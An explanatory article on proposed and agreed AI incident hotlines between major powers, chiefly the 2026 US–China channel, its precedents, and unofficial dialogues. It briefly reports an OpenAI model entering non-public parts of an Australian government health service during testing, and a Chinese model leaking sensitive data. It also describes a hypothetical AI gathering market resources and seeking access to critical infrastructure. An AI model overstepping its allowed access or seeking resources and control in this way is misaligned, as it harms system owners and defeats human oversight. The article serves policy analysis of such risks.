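# AI incident notification and hotline agreements between major powers

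## Why states would warn each other about AI failures

AI incident notification and hotline agreements let one government warn another that an AI system has failed, gone out of control or caused harm, before the other mistakes the event for an attack. They build on Cold War agreements on nuclear accidents, emergency links between leaders and encounters between warships. They are still mostly proposals, although the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

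Suppose two rival powers are in a dispute over naval exercises. On the third day, card payments begin to fail in one of them, and soon afterwards the booking systems at its largest ports stop releasing containers. Engineers check the logs and find an enormous number of requests from AI agents, many of them running on servers in the rival country. Neither government ordered this or knows what is happening, and the first country's defence minister has an hour to tell the cabinet whether it is an attack.

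An emergent agent outage is a service failure that many AI agents cause by interacting, without any one system being faulty or anyone intending it. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in software or in the world over many steps with little supervision, such as booking freight or moving money between accounts. Suppose a port's booking system slows down for an ordinary reason. Thousands of freight agents respond by rebooking, which slows the system further, and payment agents start retrying the transactions attached to the bookings. Every agent might be working as its owner intended, and an investigator who examined any one part would find nothing wrong with it. The mechanism has precedents. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper on military AI from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points to complex interactions between algorithms in financial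 markets, and to others that arose even though the algorithms were fairly simple.

### How an accident comes to look like an attack

A flood of requests from abroad can also look like a deliberate attempt to overload a system. Logs can show where the traffic came from, but seldom why it was sent. When the system is autonomous, it is also harder to tell whether anyone ordered what it did. CNAS asks, in a military case, whether an autonomous system that fires on another country's forces is sending a signal from its leaders or has gone wrong. CNAS grants that this problem is old, since governments never fully control their human soldiers. Autonomy makes it worse because the system's action may not match any human's intention. That can happen even when the software works properly, if it encounters a situation that its programmers did not foresee.

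The country hit by the outage may also have little time to decide how to respond. Waiting could harm it if the outage is the start of an attack, but responding could start a conflict if the outage is an accident. It might cut network links, disable servers in the rival country or put its forces on alert, and the rival's leaders, knowing they had attacked nobody, would see unprovoked aggression. Events may move faster than people can deliberate. Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to control, and CNAS warns that in such conditions a minor accident could escalate before anyone had time to step in.

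The state of relations also strongly affects how likely officials think it is that an outage is an attack. Suppose, hypothetically, that they judge the pattern in the logs to be five times as likely under an attack as under an accident. In a quiet year, they might start by giving a large outage a 10 per cent chance of being hostile, and the logs would raise that to about 36 per cent. In a tense week, they might start at 50 per cent, and the same logs would raise that to about 83 per cent.

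The United States experienced something similar in November 2026, though without a rival's agents in the logs. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) lists the failures and the causes that companies and agencies gave. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every flight in the country after work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable in Arkansas flooded a network with data and overwhelmed an older system. Three days later a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online transactions at several large banks. On 17 November a classified internal network at the National Security Agency slowed down during routine maintenance, and an internal update knocked out some of Apple's services. Microsoft products also failed worldwide during the same period.

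The outages came at a bad time. President Trump landed in Shenzhen on 18 November to meet Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Stan (2026) reported in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* that the outages had trailed the trip and that a risk analyst saw room for an AI security hotline. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was preparing for the same meetings, said there was "zero" information that a hostile actor had caused the outages (Associated Press, *Rubio says there's 'zero' information that U.S. outages are caused by a malign actor*, 2026).

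At home, politicians of both parties feared that foreign adversaries were secretly responsible. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) describes the hearing at which officials tried to calm them. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said there was no sign of an orchestrated foreign attack, and the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he was 98 per cent confident that there had been none. But Mullin had earlier said on television, based on conversations with technology executives, that AI might have been responsible for the grounding of flights, and the transportation secretary had offered varying explanations.

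Outside experts did not fully agree afterwards on what had caused the outages. Schneier (2026), in *Recent Outages Have Economic Causes*, held that the incidents were unrelated and did not seem to be the result of AI, though he thought it understandable that people suspected a coordinated attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?*, from early December, said the likely cause was efforts to patch vulnerabilities that AI programs had found. Both can be right, depending on how indirectly AI can contribute to something and still be said to have caused it. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that no one had "fully explained anything".

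None of these accounts describes any move towards retaliation, so the episode is evidence of confusion rather than near-war. Senior American officials contradicted one another in public even though officials could question the owners of the failed systems and the FBI's cyber teams worked on the cases from the first day. A foreign government would have had far less information. If Washington had asked Beijing on the second day whether China was responsible, Beijing could have answered for its own forces and agencies, but hardly for every company and piece of software on its territory.

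### What a message could change

In some cases the state sending a warning knows more than the state receiving it. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagined an American autonomous system that malfunctions, or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, in the South China Sea. The US military would quickly know that it had not ordered the system's actions, and could tell the Chinese military, which could not learn this by watching.

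The port case is harder, because the rival government does not know the cause. It can still say that it gave no order and is investigating, and it can put somebody with authority on the line. A bare denial is weak evidence, since an attacker would send one too. If attackers and innocent governments are equally likely to send the same words, the odds of an attack in the invented example above stay at five to one. An offer that can be checked is stronger evidence. The rival could announce that it will have the agents shut off at a stated minute, and the other government could then see whether the traffic drops. If an attacker were only a tenth as likely as an innocent government to make that offer and keep to it, the odds of an attack would fall to one to two, a probability of 33 per cent.

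The message also has to arrive before the other government makes its decision. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its cables by telegraph messenger, and Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. Ruhl uses the story to explain why the American and Soviet governments set up a direct link the following year.

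In a more recent example of reassurance, American defence officials learned in 2020 that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack in October, and General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead of any attack. Ruhl counts this among the cases in which a hotline appears to have helped, but concedes that governments classify most such exchanges and that nobody can know what would have happened without the link. This was also an easier case than the port, because nothing had broken and Milley knew what his own side was planning.

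### Confidence-building measures and the three tracks

Diplomats call steps of this kind confidence-building measures. They lower the chance of states misreading each other, and they usually stop short of arms control. Arms control requires states to give up certain weapons or certain uses of them, while a confidence-building measure can change only what each side knows about the other or how their forces behave. CNAS, following the scholar Marie-France Desjardins, sorts these measures into four kinds: sharing information, allowing inspectors and observers, setting "rules of the road" for military operations, and limiting the readiness or activity of forces.

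The record of such measures is mixed. India and China have several for their disputed border, and these did not prevent the clashes of 2020. But CNAS thinks they probably limited the death toll, because both sides generally followed earlier agreements and avoided using firearms.

Governments and experts work towards these measures through three kinds of talks. Track 1 talks are between officials. Track 2 talks involve only private experts, mostly academics, and Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts. CNAS considers Track 2 low-risk but limited in what it can achieve, because participants cannot commit their governments to anything. Some participants later take government posts and bring what they learned with them.

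### Four tools that are easy to confuse

Writers on AI incidents often say "hotline" when they mean something wider. A hotline is a standing communication link between governments for urgent messages, like the one that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963, and it does not by itself oblige either side to send any. Rules of conduct set out how forces or systems should behave when they meet. The usual model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their naval vessels.

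A notification is a message in which one government tells another that an incident has happened or is under way. Under a duty to notify, a government promises in advance to send one whenever an incident passes an agreed threshold of seriousness. The American and Soviet governments made such a promise about nuclear weapons accidents in the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, which also covered warnings of planned missile launches. A standing dialogue is a series of regular meetings. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese and American governments agreed in May 2026 to hold one.

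| Tool | Before an incident | During an incident | After an incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules of conduct | Commanders and operators learn which actions to avoid. | Each side can compare what it sees with the agreed behaviour. | Officials can argue about a breach from a written text. |
| Hotline | Staff keep the link open and test it. | Leaders or duty officers can exchange messages within minutes. | Either side can pass on corrections and findings. |
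| Duty to notify | Governments settle the threshold and decide who reports. | A government that learns of an incident must send word without waiting for a question. | The same government may owe a fuller account, if the text requires one. |
| Standing dialogue | Officials agree on terms and get to know their counterparts. | It does little, except that people know whom to ring. | Experts go through the causes and propose changes. |

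Agreements and proposals mix these. The Incidents at Sea Agreement contained rules and also provided for regular consultation. CNAS's proposed version for autonomous military systems would combine rules with notice of deployments in disputed areas, and possibly a hotline. Ruhl would add to his hotline a duty to report AI accidents, and perhaps to give notice of major AI training runs and new AI-enabled military systems, which are not accidents. The mixture is sensible, but it makes the word "channel" ambiguous. An incident channel (the US–China link agreed in September 2026 or a proposed link like it) may or may not come with a duty to use it.

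### The positions, and what divides them

One proposal is to set rules of conduct for autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles in military encounters. CNAS developed this idea in 2021 as a preliminary concept, expressly without advocating it. Ruhl gives priority to a leaders' hotline with a duty to report, for civilian as well as military AI. Another proposal would connect civilian technical staff through a standing dialogue, on the view that people who understand the systems should be the ones talking. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that regular contact has to exist before a crisis does. Alternatives to a bilateral warning system include an exchange of safety practice, binding limits on the AI systems themselves, and a multilateral arrangement.

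People who hold these positions disagree partly about whether the other government would answer a hotline call, and they define an AI incident differently. Ruhl, who favours a hotline, acknowledges that Beijing has a history of ignoring crisis links, as it did when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. The broad definition of an AI incident is an event in which an AI system's failure, misuse or unexpected behaviour causes or nearly causes serious harm, which could include both a crashed drone and a jammed port. A government also might not learn of an incident in time to warn others. A navy can usually tell that it has lost a drone, but the first person to notice trouble at the port might be an engineer at a freight company that has no contact in any ministry.

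Every confidence-building measure depends on shared interests. Washington and Moscow both wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear war. CNAS found that the United States, China and Russia do not clearly share interests in cyberspace, and that disagreements over basic definitions and some countries' wish to avoid limits on their behaviour have hampered talks there. An emergent agent outage would happen in cyberspace, so the naval precedent supports a warning about ports and payments less strongly than one about a stray drone.

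Nearly all the detailed proposals concern the United States and China, which a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua. Other states could use the same tools; India and Pakistan also have a hotline. An AI failure could also start in a third country. In another of Ruhl's scenarios, China learns that an advanced AI from a laboratory in a third state is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. Beijing and Washington might then have only minutes to act together against an AI that neither controls.

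## What the United States and China have agreed, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese leaders first promised official talks on the risks of AI in November 2023. They agreed on an incident channel almost three years later, and each government has published only about a sentence on it.

### From Woodside to Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety through talks between the two governments. The Chinese account listed a government dialogue on AI among several areas of cooperation, with less detail about its purpose. The two leaders also agreed to restore military contacts that Beijing had cut in 2022, but neither promised to warn the other about an AI failure.

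The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Technology specialists from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese one. The talks produced no joint statement or date for another meeting, and no second round followed before Biden left office in January 2025.

The two governments' accounts of the meeting suggest why. American officials said they had raised China's misuse of AI and argued for keeping lines of communication open on AI risk. Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and called for the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The most important restrictions were controls on exports of advanced chips, and US officials had told reporters before the meeting that these were not negotiable.

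This left Beijing with little to gain from a second meeting. It would have been discussing shared dangers with a government that was trying to hold back Chinese industry, and it would have won no concessions on chips. Washington had reason to refuse such concessions, because if it had made them once in exchange for safety talks, Beijing could have asked for them again. Neither government has explained publicly why the talks stopped, so this account is partly inference. The American election year also left little time for a second round.

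### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published this in almost the same words. Both also recorded that the leaders wanted to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it prudently and responsibly.

The Lima commitment is narrow. Neither government defined "human control", which could describe a president who deliberates with advisers for an hour or one who has thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. The statement also does not cover the systems that inform the decision. An AI program could misread satellite data and falsely report incoming missiles, and a second program could rank a counterstrike as the best response. If the president then ordered the counterstrike with ten minutes left, the order would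 not break the commitment, because a human made the decision.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is narrower than wording the United States had already used. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US Defense Department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision and to carrying it out. That wording would cover at least some early-warning and decision-support systems.

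The two governments also did not agree on a way to check compliance, and it is hard to see how they could have. Inspectors can count missile silos, but control over a launch decision depends on procedures and software that no nuclear power would show to a rival and that it could change overnight. The leaders did not promise to communicate either. If a Chinese early-warning program produced a false alarm and officers caught it in time, the Lima statement would not require Beijing to tell Washington, even if American satellites had already seen Chinese forces going on alert.

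People still cite the Lima commitment as a precedent, with some justification. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match them. China did so six months later, although in July it had suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments were able to agree on a specific limit to the use of AI in a field as sensitive as nuclear weapons while other talks between them were failing.

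But the promise required little change from either government, since there is no sign that either leader wanted to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Reporting AI failures is harder to accept because it exposes a government's weaknesses to a rival. The Lima agreement is therefore good evidence that the two governments can put into words a restraint they both already practise, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a duty to report. It also set a pattern for the form of later agreements. The two governments issued parallel accounts rather than a signed text, and they did the same in September 2026.

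### The summits of 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit said the two countries should build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and the governments agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) said the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. But DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists at Stanford, called the promise of the new channels for dialogue uncertain. The caution was reasonable, because Biden and Xi had promised much the same dialogue in 2023 and it had produced one meeting.

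By late July the governments were planning formal AI talks around Xi's return visit in September. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear in Washington that Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI. But Trump had resisted calls to slow AI development because he worried that a slowdown would help China catch up.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng for talks in New York on the weekend before the visit. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), which carries the Associated Press report, contrasts this with the account in Chinese state media, which mentioned only issues "relating to AI". George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, was already calling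 the mechanism an "initial outcome" that other countries might copy. This was premature, because Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

Stanciuc also reported that the negotiators had kept chip export controls out of the talks. The subject had divided the two delegations in Geneva, and excluding it probably made agreement easier in New York, although neither government has said so. The dispute has continued, and the US government has since added to it by accusing Chinese developers of copying American models.

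Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reported that Trump said before the visit that he wanted to leave the subject of AI "exactly where it is", and that Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. On the 25th, Kelly and colleagues wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel. The next day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own account, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which listed AI seventh.

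### The two texts of September 2026

The American and Chinese texts are so similar that their drafters must have worked from shared wording. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quote or paraphrase the American passages on AI.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
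| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it. | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it. |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026, in the paraphrases of Berkowitz and Stan | "in November 2026" |
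| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence". | No mention of such an agreement |

Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence" (SI), and American officials seem to use "SI incident" to mean roughly what most people would call an AI incident. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, uses the phrase to cover cyberattacks on SI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The phrase could suggest a rarer event, because researchers ordinarily use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people at nearly everything.

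If both governments read the terms this way, the difference is only in vocabulary. But an American official could still argue later that the channel was only for the most advanced models. A serious enough port jam caused by cheap freight agents, as in the case described earlier, would plainly be an AI incident under the Chinese wording. A narrow reading of the American wording might exclude it because the agents are too ordinary.

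The Chinese wording is also unclear. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, recalled a warning from China's spy chief that AI could be used for "cognitive" warfare against the government and threaten political stability. Beijing might therefore want to treat a wave of AI-written political posts as an AI incident. American officials would be unlikely to accept that, and neither text includes or excludes such posts.

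The difference between "by November" and "in November" matters less. A meeting in October would have satisfied only the first, while a meeting in November would satisfy both on the usual reading. The word "next" is slightly more informative, because it implies that the governments counted an earlier conversation, presumably the one in New York, as the first exchange.

The two governments also described the dialogue slightly differently. The White House called it "established", meaning it already existed, while the Chinese foreign ministry wrote "agree on the establishment", meaning the two sides had decided to create it. The Chinese text does, however, commit both sides to setting up a channel, and American officials have since described the channel in the same way.

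### What the governments have left open

The September texts provide for a hotline but include no duty to notify and no public threshold. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what kind of notification each side would give. A recent case shows how hard that judgement could be. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to records tied to individual patients. An American duty officer could reasonably argue for telling Beijing, because a rival would probably want to know that an American company's model had entered a foreign government's system without permission. The officer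 could also reasonably argue against it, because the known harm was small and the foreign government was Australia's.

Nobody has said who would staff the channel. The Treasury Secretary and a vice premier who handles economic affairs negotiated it, so it might run between their offices, or they might pass it to security officials or technical agencies. The choice affects response time, because 3 p.m. in Washington is 4 a.m. in Beijing in winter, and a message to one senior official's office could go unanswered for hours.

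The two militaries are working on a separate memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that they would conclude it "as soon as possible", but did not include it in its eight numbered points. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also distinguished the AI channel from the military work. A stray military drone might therefore be handled through the military channel, and a jammed port through the AI channel. An outage that hit both a port and a naval base would fall under both, and the governments have not said which office would take the lead or how the two would keep their messages consistent.

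The two governments also have not said how soon a warning must be sent or answered. A promise to warn "promptly" could run from when the incident begins, when a company notices it, or when a minister hears of it. In the port case, the defence minister has an hour before briefing the cabinet. If engineers need forty minutes to trace the traffic and officials need another thirty to approve a message, the warning arrives ten minutes late, but both groups might honestly say that they acted promptly.

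The public texts also don't specify what should happen after an alert, such as whether the sender must follow up with the cause or with evidence like server logs, or whether the receiver must hold off from retaliating while the sender investigates, or at least keep the details secret. Secrecy would matter a great deal to companies, since a useful warning could reveal a weakness that others could exploit. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, has argued that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could still misread a technical event as an attack. That seems right, because although a link between two governments lets them correct a mistake, they can't rely on it until they know what a message commits the sender to.

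Vagueness may have helped the leaders agree. Trump did not want rules that would hold back American companies, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. A communication link alone does not restrict AI development, but a detailed threshold would require Washington to learn more from its companies about their failures, and could look like the beginning of regulation. It would also have been harder to settle during a state visit.

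### What Bessent says the channel is for

Bessent has described the channel's purpose more fully than anyone else in either government, but his descriptions have varied.

In September he spoke of incidents that could affect national security. He said he wanted the two leading AI powers to go from being opaque with each other to being more transparent, as in other cross-border activity. On this account, whether an incident qualifies depends on its effects, so a payment network failure might qualify even if no advanced model was involved.

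In October Bessent told Axios that he planned to propose a notification process for when something goes wrong with AI, and that he thought Beijing would agree. According to Brown, the earlier talks with He had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state actors who might use AI for cyber or biological attacks. Bessent did not say that every one of these would trigger a warning.

Bessent was, oddly, still planning to propose a process a week after both governments had announced a channel. Brown's wording may be loose, or the leaders may have agreed on the link and left the procedure for later. The second explanation would fit Bessent's earlier remark, in the week of Xi's visit, that officials would discuss communications protocols for AI safety incidents when they met in Shenzhen.

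Bessent also told Axios that Chinese officials had not realised how powerful their open-source models were. He complained that people anywhere in the world could use these models, which anyone can download and adapt, without safeguards. He cited a case in which Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. Under a warning system that required each government to report the failures of its own models, China would have had to report this leak, even though people in the United States might well have known about it before Beijing did.

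By November Bessent had moved closer to such a rule. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, he said the two countries expected to set up a direct channel so that either could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the speech from the Treasury's published text. Bessent expected the wider dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release and ways to keep human judgement in command. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

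The phrase about each country's models fits a case such as an American laboratory losing control of an American model, but not an emergent agent outage. The agents at the port might run on Chinese servers and use American models, or the reverse, and a single company's agents might use models from both countries. There may also be no faulty model to report. Bessent had spoken in October of uncontrolled agents, but that description fits only loosely, because each of the freight agents is doing what its owner asked. His September test, the effect on national security, would cover the port outage best, but it would also cover many cyber incidents that have little to do with AI.

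Chinese officials have said far less about what they want from the channel. The foreign ministry's account gives no purpose for it beyond the word "incidents". The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* reports that Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said at the dinner where Bessent spoke that cooperation might not resolve every challenge but that "none can be resolved without it". His remark is friendly, but it does not show whether Beijing shares Bessent's idea of a serious incident or would accept a duty to report one.

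### Shenzhen, and whether the channel works

The next step was a planned meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit of 18 and 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported a week earlier that the AI dialogue there would include sharing testing methods and creating the alert channel. Bessent planned to attend.

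On 17 November, the day before Trump landed, EconoTimes reported that the governments had still announced no separate date for the AI exchange. They also had not named the channel's staff or said which incidents would qualify. As of early December, there appears to be no public report that the exchange took place, in Shenzhen or elsewhere, or that the channel is working.

It is safest to treat the channel as agreed but not yet in operation. Officials may have met without announcing it, and the two governments could test a secure link for months before mentioning it. But they had publicised each earlier step within a day or so, and Bessent had told an audience in New York what to expect. The White House would have had every reason to announce a working channel if the Shenzhen meeting had produced one. A government that faced the port outage today would have to use the older diplomatic and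 military lines, which Beijing has at times left unanswered.

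## What unofficial US–China dialogues have contributed

American and Chinese officials held no formal meeting on AI risk between the Geneva talks of May 2024 and the summits of 2026, but academics, scientists and former officials from the two countries kept meeting. A columnist in Jewish World Review counted a dozen unofficial AI discussions between Chinese and Western groups from 2023 to September 2026. The participants wrote definitions, simulated crises and proposed ways for governments to warn each other, but it is hard to establish how much of this work officials used.

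### How an idea reaches a ministry

In unofficial (Track II) dialogues, one institution in each country usually picks a delegation, and the two sides agree to keep the discussion private. Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist at Harvard, writes that participants can develop ideas, but governments decide whether to accept them, and officials need a decision from their top leaders before they can negotiate (2025).

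A series of US–China Track 1.5 dialogues on nuclear strategy began in 2004. According to Pacific Forum (2024), serving officials and active-duty officers attended in a private capacity alongside think-tank experts and retired commanders, and an agency of the US Defense Department paid nearly all the costs. Because these officers attend in a private capacity, they can say what they think about a false alarm without committing their ministries to anything. They can also report to their ministries what the other side's officers told them.

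Ideas from these dialogues also reach governments when participants brief former colleagues or when officials read a published text. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University in Beijing told Feng that Track 1.5 participants pass "feasible proposals" to decision-making departments (*Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, 2026). Such contacts seldom leave a public record, so outsiders can rarely check claims that they influenced policy.

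### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. The South China Morning Post named its early leaders as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy, later led the American team. The two teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

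Several participants explained their methods at a public event in January 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, said the teams exchanged memos but published nothing for the first few years. He thought the most useful memos were about how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that Chinese engineers don't understand these failures, they will expect China to deploy unsafe weapons quickly and will feel pressure to cut corners themselves. A Chinese memo that describes the same failures weakens the case for cutting corners.

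Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote crisis scenarios for the teams. She designed them so that either country could have been the one suffering the accident, and at in-person meetings Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. This probably made the answers more honest. An American asked what China should disclose about a stray drone can demand everything, but if the drone might be American, she has to consider what the Pentagon would be willing to reveal.

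The teams also compiled parallel glossaries so that each could see what the other meant, rather than negotiating shared definitions. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) is the first Chinese list. At a round in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

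The American list, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), now includes several terms that an incident channel would need. The glossary defines "loss of control" as a context in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Under its definition, an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" can begin when a military AI system fails and sets off a technological chain reaction that governments cannot stop quickly, or at all. The port outage fits neither definition well, because each freight agent still follows its owner's instructions and no military system has failed. The definitions are also unofficial, so a duty officer in Washington could ignore them.

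Members of the two teams addressed warnings more directly in essays written after the Lima statement. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divided a military AI crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Kahl replied with measures for the two governments to explore, including a joint classification of failures and incidents, notice of military exercises that use AI, and standard procedures for communicating when a military AI system has unintended effects. He also wanted agreed ways to verify voices and text on crisis lines, since AI can now imitate both.

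Two Chinese contributors differed in emphasis on the role of trust. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, wrote that rebuilding basic trust was the only viable path to confidence-building measures on AI. Her colleague Sun Chenghao also thought technical agreements would be fragile without political trust, but he proposed that crisis channels carry technical evidence to help distinguish a genuine failure from a hostile act. When Washington proposed an AI warning system in September 2026, Sun said the system did not require the two sides to establish strategic trust first (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). The dialogue's history supports him, as its organisers credit its survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust (Brookings, *From Geneva*, 2026).

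### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are mainly meetings of scientists, and include people from outside the United States and China. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first in Britain in October 2023. One of their aims was to inform talks between governments, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The signatories of the meeting's statement, IDAIS (2023), already wanted governments to track AI incidents.

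IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, went further. It proposed that each state create an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents within its jurisdiction. These authorities would meet through an international body and commit to registering AI models, reporting incidents, preparing contingency plans and setting "tripwires", meaning agreed warning signs that trigger action. They would also draw up a global plan for severe incidents. States could enforce the arrangements by making access to their markets depend on compliance.

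This plan addresses a problem that a hotline does not solve. Beijing could warn anyone about the freight agents only if some Chinese office knew about them, and the Venice signatories wanted such an office to exist. But they did not specify how serious an incident must be before an authority reports it, how quickly it must do so, or whether a rival government would receive the report.

The signatories also warned that interactions between AI systems could create risks that are hard to predict, which comes close to describing an emergent agent outage. They proposed monitoring systems after release, with measures such as central incident databases and reports on where AI is used in critical systems. They did not connect this monitoring to emergency messages between governments.

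Later meetings moved to other subjects. Scientists who met in Shanghai in July 2025 called for red lines and for research into AI that is safe by design, according to *Special Edition*, an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China. The London meeting of April 2026 dealt with cyberattacks and biological misuse by people outside government. Its full statement appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The signatories wanted governments to share technical signs of AI-enabled cyberattacks across borders, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Such data might help an investigator recognise a criminal attack on the port, but would help less if there were no attacker.

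### Company talks and other recent dialogues

In January 2024 the *Financial Times* revealed that Western AI companies had been meeting Chinese experts in secret. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* summarises the story. Scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere travelled to Geneva in July and October 2023, with the governments' knowledge. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. Companies took part only on the Western side; DailyAI reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend. No joint statement from the talks appears to be public, so no particular proposal can be traced to them.

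A broader Track II group met in Beijing in October 2025 and published its conclusions as the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The participants recommended a high-level dialogue on "loss of control" among leading AI laboratories and safety experts, shielded from disputes between the two governments. They also wanted contact points that would survive changes of administration, though for digital economy issues in general rather than for AI emergencies. They noted that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese official invited to discuss an "AI *anquan* incident" could therefore reasonably prepare to talk about foreign hackers while the American official prepared to talk about a malfunctioning model.

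Nuclear specialists held a second China–US dialogue in 2025 on "fail-safe" measures, which guard against the accidental or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, summarised the dialogue and set out plans for a third round in Beijing around October 2026 and a possible workshop with British, French and Russian participants.

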